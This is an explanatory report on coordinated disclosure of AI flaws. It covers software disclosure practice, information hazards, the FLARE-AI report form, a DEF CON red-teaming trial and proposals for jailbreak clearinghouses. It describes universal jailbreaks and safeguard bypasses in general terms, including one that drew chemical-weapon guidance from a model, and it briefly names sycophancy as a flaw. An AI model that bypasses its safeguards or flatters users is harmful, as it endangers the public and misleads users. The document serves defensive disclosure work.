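# Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws and the handling of hazardous findings

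## How software flaws are disclosed and where AI findings differ

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Security researchers and software companies developed the practice over about three decades for flaws in ordinary software. People who test AI systems now face the same decisions about whom to tell, in what form, how soon, and how much to make public, but over a wider range of findings. An outsider may find a programming error in a chatbot's website, a pattern of biased answers, a way past a model's safeguards, or signs that a model could help someone make a weapon.

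The finder is the person or group that discovers the flaw. The vendor makes the affected product, though volunteer maintainers often fill this role for open-source software. A coordinator is an organization that receives reports, notifies affected parties and helps decide when to publish. An embargo is the agreed period during which those who know of a finding keep it from the public.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. During the 1990s, many finders grew frustrated with vendors who were slow to act on reports, and some took up "full disclosure", publishing everything immediately. As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) decided that from October 9, 2000 it would publish the vulnerabilities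 it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with room for exceptions. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he granted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

CERT/CC still applies a 45-day deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it argues that large organizations already find 45 days tough and that a shorter deadline would not realistically help. It also rejects waiting for a patch however long it takes because, in its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

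### A software case: PHP in 2026

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. In 2026, two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, went through all of these stages and had problems at most of them. Under certain conditions, either vulnerability let an attacker with no account run code on a web server. The press called the pair PHP2Shell (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

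One of the two PHP flaws came up in an outside security audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP officials took no action then, and that the two flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after AI companies reviewed the code. Reports about PHP's core go to a small security team of community members and paid developers. The team first triages each report, working out whether it is real and how urgent it is. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team doesn't judge a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it.

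Fixing the older flaw took far longer than confirming it. Engineers feared that one fix would break existing websites, another would open a new way to crash servers, and a third would require changes to many outside extensions. The team decided by consensus, few people knew that part of the code well, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw for a full takeover. Greig reports, citing the maintainers' statement, that work stalled and restarted for months.

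An embargo keeps a flaw secret while maintainers and the companies that redistribute the software prepare their releases. When it coordinates a case, CERT/CC typically sends the vendor and the finder a draft notice one to two weeks before publication, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It may also tell trusted outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Each added recipient can help with the repair but could also leak the information. In the PHP case, Chainguard, a company that sells hardened builds of open-source software, shipped the fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, pointed to reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and called the decision wrong. The flaws' catalog numbers also leaked, and the PHP project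 brought its release forward, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

On October 21, 2026, the project released four corrected versions and a public advisory describing the flaws and explaining how to update. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone running PHP to update at once. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. In November the project had to patch seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). OpenAI has since developed a five-stage response plan based on the case, in which maintainers decide who learns first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

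### Numbers, scores and bounties

The catalog numbers that leaked were identifiers from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the US nonprofit MITRE has run since 1999. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-109618, one of the PHP flaws. It lets vendors, journalists and system administrators confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Many vendors have authority to number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC prefers that they do so. CERT/CC assigns the number itself when no affected vendor has that authority, when one declines to use it, or when several vendors share a flaw and nobody is clearly in charge. After publication, the record passes to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog.

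Both PHP flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates scores from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (altering it) and availability (stopping the service). Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attacker can work over the internet or must be at the keyboard, and whether the attack requires an account or a victim's help. The CVSS base score measures severity, not the probability of an attack. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws, a figure that Cornelißen (2026) cites in *100.000 CVEs* in arguing that teams should patch by risk instead of score.

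A bug bounty program pays outsiders to report flaws. Netscape, an early browser company, started one in 1995, and firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run them for many clients, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A bounty gives the finder a reason to report privately. It also lets the vendor decide which flaws qualify, so someone who finds a flaw outside the program's scope may earn nothing and have no obvious place to report it.

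### Deadlines

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the usual reference point for disclosure deadlines. In 2020 it said that vendors had fixed 97.7 percent of its reported flaws within that time, according to Security Magazine. This shows that vendors can meet such a deadline, but not how much the deadline sped up their fixes, because there was no comparison group of vendors without one.

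From 2021 vendors had 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met the deadline, 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, ended the extra 30 days and announced a schedule of shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later with cuts for the flaws that the company reports to others. The current terms are these, with Project Zero's taken from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*:

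| Publisher | Usual time from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 1, 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days |

Both companies made the change because of AI. A 90-day embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the same flaw first, and Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Silvanovich's team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Tallies collected by Cornelißen also show a rise in publicly listed vulnerabilities, from 48,150 CVE entries in all of 2025 to about 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November.

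The two companies disagree on details that matter for AI findings too. Anthropic gives severe flaws less time. Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich considers such a wait nearly useless because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Google's threat analysts offer some support for her view. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that they attributed the year's rise in exploitation more to fast attacks with high-risk exploits than to a surge in previously unknown flaws.

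### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms, including data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a capable person can work out the details once they know that a thing is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent option among many, even if the facts are already public. The leaked PHP identifiers are an attention hazard, since an attacker learns little from a bare number except that a search may turn up a flaw. Willis (2025) judged that risk small when Project Zero began to announce, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would fall, while withholding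 all technical detail. Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary may infer that whatever is hidden must be valuable. His paper catalogs these harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of openness, so it offers terms for discussing disclosure without a rule for deciding when to disclose.

### Four kinds of AI finding

Software security mostly deals with vulnerabilities, but work on AI needs broader terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared report form, defines four. A flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that violates an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A vulnerability has the same definition as a hazard, but security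 professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. The PHP error was a vulnerability while it sat unexploited in the code, and a break-in through it would have been an incident.

These terms describe how far a problem has gone. The type of problem matters at least as much for disclosure, because it determines how the problem could be fixed and whether the report can do harm.

Some findings about AI products are ordinary security bugs. In March 2023 an error in an open-source library, unrelated to the language model, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the service offline and worked with the library's maintainers on a patch. A technical report of such a bug is dangerous until the patch is in place and much less dangerous afterwards, which is the situation CVD was designed for.

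A behavioral flaw is a harmful pattern in what a model says or does. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Fixing such a flaw means using new training data or retraining the model, and success is a lower error rate rather than a complete fix at a single moment. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested again in 2019, the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies outside that audit, Amazon and Kairos, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that being named helped, though five companies are too few to prove much. Such a report gives an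 attacker almost nothing useful, so a long embargo would mainly protect the vendor's reputation.

Jailbreaks, or safeguard bypasses, are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks developed on open models also worked against commercial chatbots from several companies. They notified the companies before publishing. A developer can respond by training the model to refuse or by adding filters that screen requests and answers, but either fix may stop the reported prompts and miss similar ones. A jailbreak report needs more care than a typical bug report because a working jailbreak is text that anyone can copy and use without programming. How much harm it could do depends on what the model can do without the safeguard. Publishing a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, may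 be harmful, while publishing a prompt that makes a chatbot swear is not.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm, whether or not any safeguard has failed. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out, from its tests, that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model had not malfunctioned, so "hazard" fits better than "flaw". With no error to correct, the developer can put safeguards around the ability, try to train the knowledge out, limit who may use the model, or decline to release it. Reports of dangerous capabilities are also the most dangerous to share, because the strongest evidence that a model gives useful help with a weapon is the help itself, a data hazard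 in Bostrom's sense. Even from a summary, a reader may learn which model to try and on which problem.

### Why AI strains the software model

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that machine learning needs its own disclosure process, with an independent panel to settle disputes and automated checks of reported flaws. Several features of AI systems make the software process a poor fit.

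Software teams triage reports by trying to reproduce the flaw, as in the PHP team's rule. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. Suppose a harmful answer appears with probability *p* on each attempt, independently. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, a developer who tries 20 times has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing the problem and may well close a valid report. Reaching 95 percent takes roughly 300 attempts. Yet at a million uses a day, the same flaw produces about 10,000 harmful answers daily. The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair, so a failure rate of about 1 percent could remain even after 300 clean attempts. A useful report of an AI flaw therefore needs a failure rate and a number of trials, while a list of steps could be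 enough for a software flaw.

The system may also change while the finder is writing up the flaw. A company that hosts its own model can alter the model, its standing instructions or its filters at any time without announcing it. If the behavior then disappears, the finder cannot tell whether somebody fixed the flaw or an unrelated update hid it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the route of access and the user's location. Longpre and colleagues also point out that one product name, such as Claude, covers many versions, modes and outside applications. Most of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Hosting does have one advantage over ordinary software, which is that the developer's fix reaches every user of the hosted service at once, and nobody has to install an update.

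A flaw in one developer's model can also appear in other developers' models. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products contain the same component, and Willis describes how long a repair can take to get from the component's maker to the companies that build on it. In that case, though, one repair from the maker can serve them all. Two language models can share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways, and with no common code to patch, each developer has to devise and test its own remedy. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company separately. If one company publishes on its own schedule, it could expose all the others.

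Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove the last step of the software process. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall or patch copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone can keep using the old version. Flaws in hardware, critical infrastructure or technical standards pose a similar problem. CERT/CC extends its schedule for these, and Anthropic negotiates a timeline with the vendor. Project Zero has granted only five exceptions in 12 years, including for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown. In all of those cases, a delay gave time for a repair or workaround. When thousands of people have already downloaded a model with a dangerous capability, there may be no repair to wait for during an embargo.

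## One report form for every kind of AI flaw

Many people who find a flaw in an AI system do not know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI flaw researchers were unaware of the reporting options at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one suited which flaw. Even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports. Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36 percent had no established way to disclose a flaw.

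A finder who locates the right address must then fill in a form that differs from every other organization's. This is especially burdensome for transferable flaws, which are found in one AI system but also affect others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organizations, and that filling in their forms could take a day or more. In practice, Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email the developer and hear nothing more or post the flaw on social media.

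Finders often cannot tell whether a problem is a vulnerability, an incident or a hazard, and organizations use those words differently. A single form that accepts all three lets finders report a problem without first classifying it correctly, and they only have to write it up once. But a biased answer and a jailbreak need very different handling afterwards, so the form has to collect enough detail to tell them apart without asking for so much that people give up halfway.

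### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues made an early attempt at such a process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in 2024. They defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the developer's stated intent and scope for a model. The developer states these in an extended model card, a document describing what the model is for, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. For example, a developer might state in an image generator's card that its pictures are free of demographic bias, and a finder could then report evidence that they are not.

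This definition gives finders and developers a common standard, but it also benefits developers who promise little. Cattell and colleagues noted that the model card for one model from the French company Mistral was too sparse for their process. They proposed a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They did not specify how many users would be enough. FLARE-AI later adopted a broader definition, under which a breach of an implicit policy counts as a flaw.

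They also considered how much evidence a report needs, since everyone expects a machine learning system to make some mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from one spam message that slips past an email filter, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs new training data. But an easy method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting, and some other failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

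The proposed template is short, with space for the vendor, system and reporter, a description of the flaw, an explanation of how it contradicts the model card, and a table of sample inputs and outputs. The developer checks that the samples support the description and then decides whether they violate the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at company data too sensitive to show the finder. If the developer accepts it, they keep the samples and run them again on later versions, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

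### The trial at DEF CON 32

The authors helped organize a trial in August 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. AI Village, the group that hosted both this event and the previous year's, says participants in the earlier one had looked for single examples of models behaving badly. This time the organizers wanted proper evaluations.

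*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A panel drawn mainly from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor. It judged whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one instance of a known type of failure, which could have been bad luck, instead of a systematic flaw. On the first day the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures, but so many single-prompt jailbreaks arrived that it stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel at first refused his single prompts, and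 again when it stopped paying for jailbreaks of this kind. He went on to produce more systematic evidence and won $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have quit without the early small payments.

Another participant, a policy researcher, found a problem that had little to do with security. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and the researcher showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to exclude legal advice. The change warns careful users but does not stop the model from answering legal questions from others.

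Some of the lessons apply to the design of a report form. While processing reports, the panel found that the event's version of WildGuard had a more permissive setting than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see that setting, and a report naming only "OLMo" would have left it out. The event's software also recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit the failures and leave out the successes. An ordinary web form has no such record. The panel could also consult experts, including lawyers, on difficult cases, and it relied on members' outside studies to judge whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance.

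McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without staff who could talk participants through their reports in person. Several participants learned to write good reports, but only after repeated feedback. The event had no comparison group, and nearly all the participants were hackers, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary users would submit from home. Still, it suggests that a template alone will not produce the statistical evidence developers want.

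### The 2025 proposal

A 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI led to a broader proposal in 2025 by 34 authors from 24 organizations. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes the proposal's three parts.

The first is a standard flaw report, with a checklist for testers working in good faith. The report lists the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help a developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, the paper recommends also reporting how often the bad answer appears.

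The second part is for developers. Each should run a reporting program with a broad scope that lets people submit reports anonymously and stay in touch while the flaw is being fixed, which a plain email address does not provide. Developers should also offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. According to the paper, current terms of service can deter testing because many prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. The third part is an independent center that would pass reports to everyone affected.

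The rest of the proposal makes the report form more useful. A finder who fears losing an account may not submit even an easy form, and a standard format saves little work if each recipient keeps its reports to itself. It also makes the plan harder to carry out, since companies would have to change their policies and someone would have to fund the center. The researchers began with the form, which they could build themselves.

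### What existing forms collect

Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI has two of them, and Anthropic and Google have one each. The others include systems run by government and security bodies, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. The table gives some of the results, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

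| Reporting system | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws (through Bugcrowd) | 7 | 4 | No |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 53 | 15 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other affected parties. The last figure counts processes whether or not they are used, and Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

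Longer forms do not always collect proportionately more information. MITRE ATLAS's form has 53 fields covering 19 categories of information, while OpenAI's has seven fields covering 11. Nearly all the forms also omit some useful questions. Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a finder has already gone public or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

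The researchers chose these systems for their prominence, so the counts describe well-known channels, not the whole industry. One of the 12 is a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Some governments use it internally, but it has no public form yet. The researchers looked at most of the forms in mid-2025, and some may have changed since.

Between June and August 2025, the designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from groups such as incident databases, coordinators and bug bounty platforms. Finders mostly wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports mostly wanted more detail. The designers made some small changes as a result, such as relabeling "policy violations" as "potential policy violations" because the original label sounded as if the finder was admitting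 to one. They also split severity into harm to individuals and harm to society, after academics pointed out that sycophancy may look minor in one conversation but become serious across millions.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the finder answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and the form shows directions to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

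These answers also determine which later questions appear. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is plausible. A finder can submit after completing six required fields or continue through as many as 30. The paper's technical appendix lists the core fields as a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. Contact details became optional after the consultation, so it is unclear what the identifier contains in an anonymous report.

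The finished report is a file that software can read. The basic version uses JSON, a common text format in which each piece of information has a label. A second version uses JSON-LD, which links those labels to shared definitions. For example, a field for the affected system can point to that product's name, version and web page, so that one organization's database and another's ticketing system interpret it the same way. General labels such as "author" come from Schema.org, a vocabulary already common on the web, and FLARE-AI adds its own labels for AI. The designers also wrote tools to convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and others use.

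By default, the system stores nothing on its servers. Finders can download the file and use it as they like, or choose recipients from a list the software suggests. Sending a report to several developers at once is central to the plan, but at the launch on July 1, 2026, Zhu and colleagues called the website a demo and said that only a few organizations received reports from it. One planned route is through CERT/CC, whose experts would review a report and contact affected companies if warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

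### Two reports compared

Two hypothetical cases show how one form can cover very different findings. In the first, a tester sends a hiring tool 500 pairs of résumés, identical except for names that suggest different ethnic groups. The tool recommends 60 percent of the résumés with one group's names and 48 percent of those with the other's. In the second, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots.

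| Part of the report | Biased hiring tool | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | Yes, an employer has used it to reject applicants | No known case |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No | No |
| Report type | Real-world incident | Vulnerability |
| System | Product, version and employer's website | Three models, with versions and means of access |
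| Type of flaw | Biased recommendations | Safeguard bypass |
| Description | Equally qualified applicants receive different recommendations | One method works across many kinds of request that the models normally refuse |
| Impact | Discrimination and lost job opportunities | Possible help with serious crimes |
| Time | Dates of the test | Dates of the test |
| Useful optional details | Number of pairs, both rates, the developer's promises about fairness | Success rate on each model, number of attempts, plans to publish |

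The hiring report is strong because it has numbers. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The developer may still not accept it as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues discussed nearly this case. If the model card promises equal treatment and allows for no error, any gap strictly violates it, but their panel might still decline to recognize a gap within industry standards. FLARE-AI has a field for the policy that the finder thinks the system violated, but no panel to settle disputes.

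The first screening question can also be hard to answer. If the tester had studied the hiring tool before any employer used it, the same evidence would have led to a hazard report. The FLARE-AI paper's sample report describes a technique that recovered part of a commercial model's inner workings. It records that real-world harm had occurred, but another person could reasonably have answered no, because the finder discovered the weakness through testing.

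For the jailbreak, a general description is enough to alert the three companies, but they will need the prompts to reproduce it. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. The downloaded file, however, contains everything the finder entered, so a finder who emails it to a public database would also send the jailbreak.

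Neither case needs a failure rate to count as complete, because statistical evidence is optional. This keeps the form short but lets a finder submit a single bad answer, the kind of report that the DEF CON panel most often sent back. FLARE-AI makes it easier to get a report to a developer but does not ensure that the developer can confirm it.

### No separate route for weapons-relevant content

The three screening questions single out only child sexual abuse material. Appendix C.3 of the FLARE-AI paper likewise describes a procedure only for that material, although it refers to "illegal or highly sensitive content", which might include instructions for a weapon. The form has no warning, block or separate recipient for reports containing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) content. A finder who has obtained dangerous instructions from a model could paste them into the description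 and send them to every organization on the list.

The stated reason for the existing screen is mainly legal. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when someone holds it as evidence, so a report containing it could put both sender and recipient at legal risk. Weapons information may be lawful to hold but still dangerous to pass on, and a screen based on legal liability will not catch it. The choice of consulted organizations may also help explain the gap, since they include Thorn, which works on child safety, but none that focuses mainly on CBRN weapons.

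This is a real possibility for a general form. Knight's WIRED article on the launch, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), gives a chatbot's bomb-making recipe as an example of what people could report through FLARE-AI. The child-safety experts suggested sending detailed evidence only to the proper authorities and giving FLARE-AI a version without the sensitive material, which is a possible model for such cases. Longpre and colleagues do not extend that idea to weapons, and doing so would require an authority ready to receive the evidence.

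They do acknowledge the related danger that gathering reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. Storing nothing centrally reduces that risk for FLARE-AI itself, but does little to protect the copies once a report has gone to several recipients.

### Effects that remain untested

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws or helps developers repair them sooner. Longpre and colleagues list its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. Their evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Those sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Because every participant had agreed to file a report, the sessions could not measure how many people would have reported nothing without the form. Longpre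 and colleagues also state that fewer people abandon the form when its questions appear gradually, but they give no figures.

Experience with ordinary software gives some reason for optimism. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. But those companies were responding to disclosure, often with a deadline, and a better form neither sets a deadline nor obliges anyone to act. A useful test would track similar flaws reported through FLARE-AI and through developers' existing channels, and compare how many the developers confirmed, how long repairs took and how many other affected companies heard about them.

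An easier form could also make recipients' work harder. At DEF CON, each of the 200 reports needed something like a small peer review. In July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private program after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team about a similar problem, in which many reports differ only slightly in their prompts, and suggested software to detect near-duplicates. The paper does not list this suggestion among its major design changes. Bugcrowd filters submissions to its commercial clients by the finder's past record, which is difficult to do when finders are anonymous.

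The form will also save less effort if organizations adopt competing ones. FLARE-AI is meant to connect existing systems, not replace them, and its website lists 15. It is not a tool for legally required reports and does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, about five weeks after FLARE-AI's launch, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, presented SAFE, a separate platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Unless the two can exchange reports, a finder who wants to reach everyone may still have to submit a report through each.

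## An independent center that passes reports to all affected developers

When a flaw affects several companies' models, the first company to hear of it can fix its own product and tell nobody else. Warning a rival takes staff time, reveals a weakness in the company's own model and helps the rival avoid an embarrassing failure. Longpre and colleagues cite such competitive incentives as a reason that reports often don't reach the other companies.

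People who find a flaw in one model often cannot alert every other affected developer. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told the university that someone who spots a problem in one model is not checking for the same weakness at all the other vendors or the companies that build on their models. A finder who does know that other companies are affected may not be free to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the confidentiality terms of developers' bounty programs leave it unclear whether a finder may report the same jailbreak to a second company.

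Developers sometimes warn each other. Anthropic said in an early policy statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that it was piloting a process in which AI labs tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. But a company in such a process still chooses what to pass on. An independent coordinator would receive the finding directly from the finder and could warn everyone affected, whatever the first company preferred.

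### Two designs

The 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting included an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to handle all kinds of flaws. Longpre and Appel give two reasons for it. First, reporting a transferable flaw before everyone has fixed it carries extra risk, so someone must manage the timing. Second, AI models reach the public through long supply chains, and companies often build a model into a product without announcing it, so it is hard to list everyone who could use a report. The center would send reports to data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and help settle requests to extend it.

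The center would route reports by tags. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to the tag "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models, while government agencies subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". A report with both tags would reach both Meta and the agencies. This could let a small staff handle many reports, but a company would not receive a report if the finder left out the tag the company subscribes to.

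Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would deal mainly with jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Both have had trouble reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers, but he and Barton-Cooper write that labs still dispute how severe his findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

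The proposed clearinghouse would take reports year-round from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are. It would grade each finding against a standard rubric, with outside specialists confirming whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. During the embargo, it would help labs share remedies, for instance by hosting examples for training their filters. Afterwards, it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by the labs, help the finder publish with credit, and release statistics on the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

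### One jailbreak through both designs

Suppose a finder has a jailbreak that works on chatbots from companies A and B. It also works on company C's chatbot, but the finder has not tried it there. Company D runs a tutoring app on A's model.

| Who learns of it | Disclosure Coordination Center | Jailbreak clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Companies A and B | When the center routes the tagged report | After the clearinghouse has vetted the finder and graded the finding |
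| Company C | Only if it subscribes to a broader tag, such as one for all jailbreaks | Only if somebody checks its model and finds that it is affected |
| Company D | If it subscribes to the tag for A's model | No direct notice, so it depends on A's fix |
| Government agencies | When the center routes the report, if they subscribe to a matching tag | At the same time as the companies |
| The public | After a delay that the center sets | After the embargo, through the finder's own account and the published statistics |

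The center would probably warn A and B sooner than the clearinghouse, which would check each report before passing it on if it works in the order that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Those checks would spare the companies many weak reports. At the DEF CON trial, the panel returned most reports at the first stage of review. A center that forwarded everything would leave that work to each recipient. For a severe jailbreak, though, a week of grading would delay work on a fix by a week. A clearinghouse could send an early warning and grade the finding afterwards, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not discuss this.

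Both designs could miss Company C. A finder can tag only the models they have tested or suspect, and the clearinghouse proposal calls for notifying "all affected labs" without explaining how to identify them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a government-run process for identifying affected models. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and try them on models from across the industry. An independent center could do the same, but it would need the developers' permission, because probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use.

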